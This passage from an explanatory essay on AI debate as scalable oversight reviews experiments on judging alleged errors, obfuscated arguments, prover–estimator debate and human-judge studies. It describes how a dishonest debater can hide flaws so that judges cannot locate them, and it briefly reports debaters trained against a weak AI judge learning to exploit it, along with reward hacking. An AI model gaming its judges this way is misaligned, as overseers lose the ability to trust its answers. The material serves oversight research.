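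A second test compared how well models answer questions with how well they judge alleged errors. The researchers treated the judgments of a stronger model, GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting, as correct. By that standard, GPT-3.5 answered 16% of questions correctly, but its verdicts on alleged errors were right 95% of the time. Across the eight models, accuracy ranged from 16% to 99% for answers and from 88% to 96% for verdicts. This supports the idea that judging a specific alleged error takes much less skill than solving the problem.

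There are several reasons not to read too much into these results:

- The adjudicators could use any tool, including language models, so the experiment doesn't measure what people can judge by themselves.
- Models settled most of the disputes. If all the judges made the same mistake, no person saw it.
- Nobody alleged an error in the 1,201 accepted answers, so they never reached the judges at all.
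- GPT-5.4 may share the other models' mistakes, and its errors would then count as correct verdicts.
- The judges' instructions treated a concession as confirmation of the error. A weak model could sometimes get the verdict right just by noticing that the other side had given in.

The sample questions also resemble textbook exercises, such as finding the singular points of a given curve. An expert could probably check a complete answer to most of them. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure works on short problems, but not whether it would work on a thousand-page argument.

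Some wrong answers did survive. GPT-5.4 compared 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question and classified 160 pairs (4.2%) as contradictory. At least one answer in each contradictory pair must be wrong. The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of answers from the strongest models. But two wrong answers with the same mistake don't contradict each other, so this method can't find every error that survived.

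### When neither side can find the flaw

In the account book, each system could identify which half contained the mistake. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described "obfuscated arguments", in which nobody can locate the mistake even though both debaters know there is one.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number from the same challenge as RSA-260. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor. The dishonest debater can keep splitting each range in half, and the honest one still won't know which claim to dispute.

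Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one proves little. They were more worried by debates between people about physics problems, such as one about icebergs. They could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied, and saw no easy way to find the flaw without looking at every step.

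An argument with one wrong step among many can look just like a correct one. Like the Kepler referees, a judge who checks only some of the steps could easily miss the wrong one and find no errors, which is also what the judge would find in a correct argument. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being the wrong one, and a dishonest debater could say the same about a correct argument.

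Barnes and Christiano had fixed several other problems in debate. For example, a debater might use an ambiguous word and later pretend to have meant something else. They dealt with this by letting the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that hadn't seen the rest of the debate. But they had no solution for obfuscated arguments. They concluded that people could trust an argument only if it was short enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to hold up despite a few flaws. They also thought that many important decisions couldn't be justified by arguments of either kind.

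Formal proofs avoid this problem, but it remains for long arguments that only people can judge.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

The 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues offers a partial solution called prover–estimator debate. One system, the prover, splits its answer into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each claim is true, not find the false one. The prover then chooses a claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim until it reaches one that a person can judge.

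Suppose the prover splits a false answer into ten claims, one of which is false, and neither system can identify the false one. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover chooses is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover's reward depends on the size of these errors, so it gains very little by hiding a flaw that it can't find.

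The guarantee for an honest prover has two main conditions. First, the prover must know whether each smaller claim in its argument is true. Second, the argument must be stable, which means that small doubts about the claims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of changing, where ρ is fairly small.

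For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ is 4 here, so if each study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of changing. But for an argument whose 1,000 steps must all be right, ρ is 1,000, and a 0.1% doubt about each step could be enough to undermine the conclusion.

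An estimator can therefore defeat a correct but unstable argument by expressing slight doubts about many of its steps. The researchers accept this weakness to avoid rewarding false arguments. They suggest using Lean for mathematical claims, which are often unstable, and prover–estimator debate for claims based on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

The theorem has other limits. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each split. With ten claims, that factor is over a billion. The guarantee also applies to average rewards over many debates, so any single verdict may be wrong.

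The paper's history shows how hard such arguments are to check. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability, which Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected. According to the acknowledgements, Lean rejected Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof.

### Do debates help real people judge?

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment that favoured debate. The debaters were people, many of them from New York University's debate team, who had read a science fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge hadn't read the story and saw only the arguments and short quotations from it. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

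Judges were right 84% of the time with a debate and 74% with a single adviser, and debates were about a third shorter. When a judge got a debate wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46% of cases, and the judge had stopped too early in 33%. With an adviser, 52% of errors arose because the adviser had obscured the evidence. Better debaters might therefore make judges more accurate, whereas a better adviser could mislead them more. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, debate had no advantage.

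The debaters' quotations gave judges evidence they couldn't otherwise see, which may explain much of the benefit. Debate has not consistently beaten judges who simply answer the question when both have the same information, according to the review of earlier work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

In experiments by Carro and colleagues, 507 people answered questions about little-known science and technology, such as whether supersonic airliners ever flew commercially. About half the participants began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Among people who heard from a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a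 significant change.

An accuracy of 57.6% is an encouraging improvement, but it isn't far above the 50% that guessing would give. Weighted votes among several judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. In another experiment, people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase could easily have been due to chance.

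Debate helped AI judges less reliably than it helped people. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop was not statistically significant. So we can't assume that results from AI judges apply to people, or that results from people apply to AI judges.

The way a case is presented can also sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who committed a crime in a detective story. Changing how one side presented its case, without changing the facts of the story, moved verdicts towards that side by about 9 percentage points on average, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The researchers had selected presentations that changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so an ordinary debate might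 show a smaller effect. But training would also select for persuasive presentation, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

Carro and colleagues summarise some early evidence about training. In one 2026 experiment, training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another, training through debate produced less reward hacking than a standard method that uses AI feedback.

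Debate may also work less well as the gap in ability grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes Engels's tests of four kinds of oversight. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but the success rates of all four fell as the supervised system became stronger. One possible response is to make the systems cooperate instead of each trying to win. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), they try to reduce their disagreement to a simple point that a weak judge can check.

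### Errors that no single step reveals

All these methods work best when a mistake appears at a specific place in the solution, which an omission, such as costs left out of a spreadsheet, does not. But if the forty-page bakery plan never mentions insurance, a critic can say so, and the plan's author can refute this only by naming a page that does. If the author can't, the judge has good evidence of the omission without reading the whole plan. Similarly, under Marro and colleagues' rules, an answer can lose because it leaves out a step that the checker needs.

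This helps only if the critic thinks of what is missing. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about where to go on holiday. One system recommends Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of either fact, and might have chosen Bali if neither system had mentioned the passport.

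Poor overall design is harder to reduce to a short claim. Every function in a program may work, even if the connections between them make each future change slow and risky. A critic can point to one awkward connection, but a single one may not matter. To decide whether the whole design is bad, the judge has to understand both it and an alternative design well enough to compare them.

Some faults appear only across many decisions, so judging one decision won't reveal them. A company might have a plausible reason for rejecting each of 500 job applicants, yet reject women twice as often as equally qualified men. A short calculation can reveal the difference, but someone still has to check that the applicants were equally qualified. For other faults, the evidence may not exist yet, as with a diet whose effects take years to appear.

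Debate can also end in a disagreement about values. Two systems might agree on every forecast for the bakeries but disagree about whether to aim for making a profit within two years or staying open for ten. The dispute is short and easy to understand, but neither side has made a mistake that a witness could expose. Raters can say which goal they prefer, but the owners may want something else.
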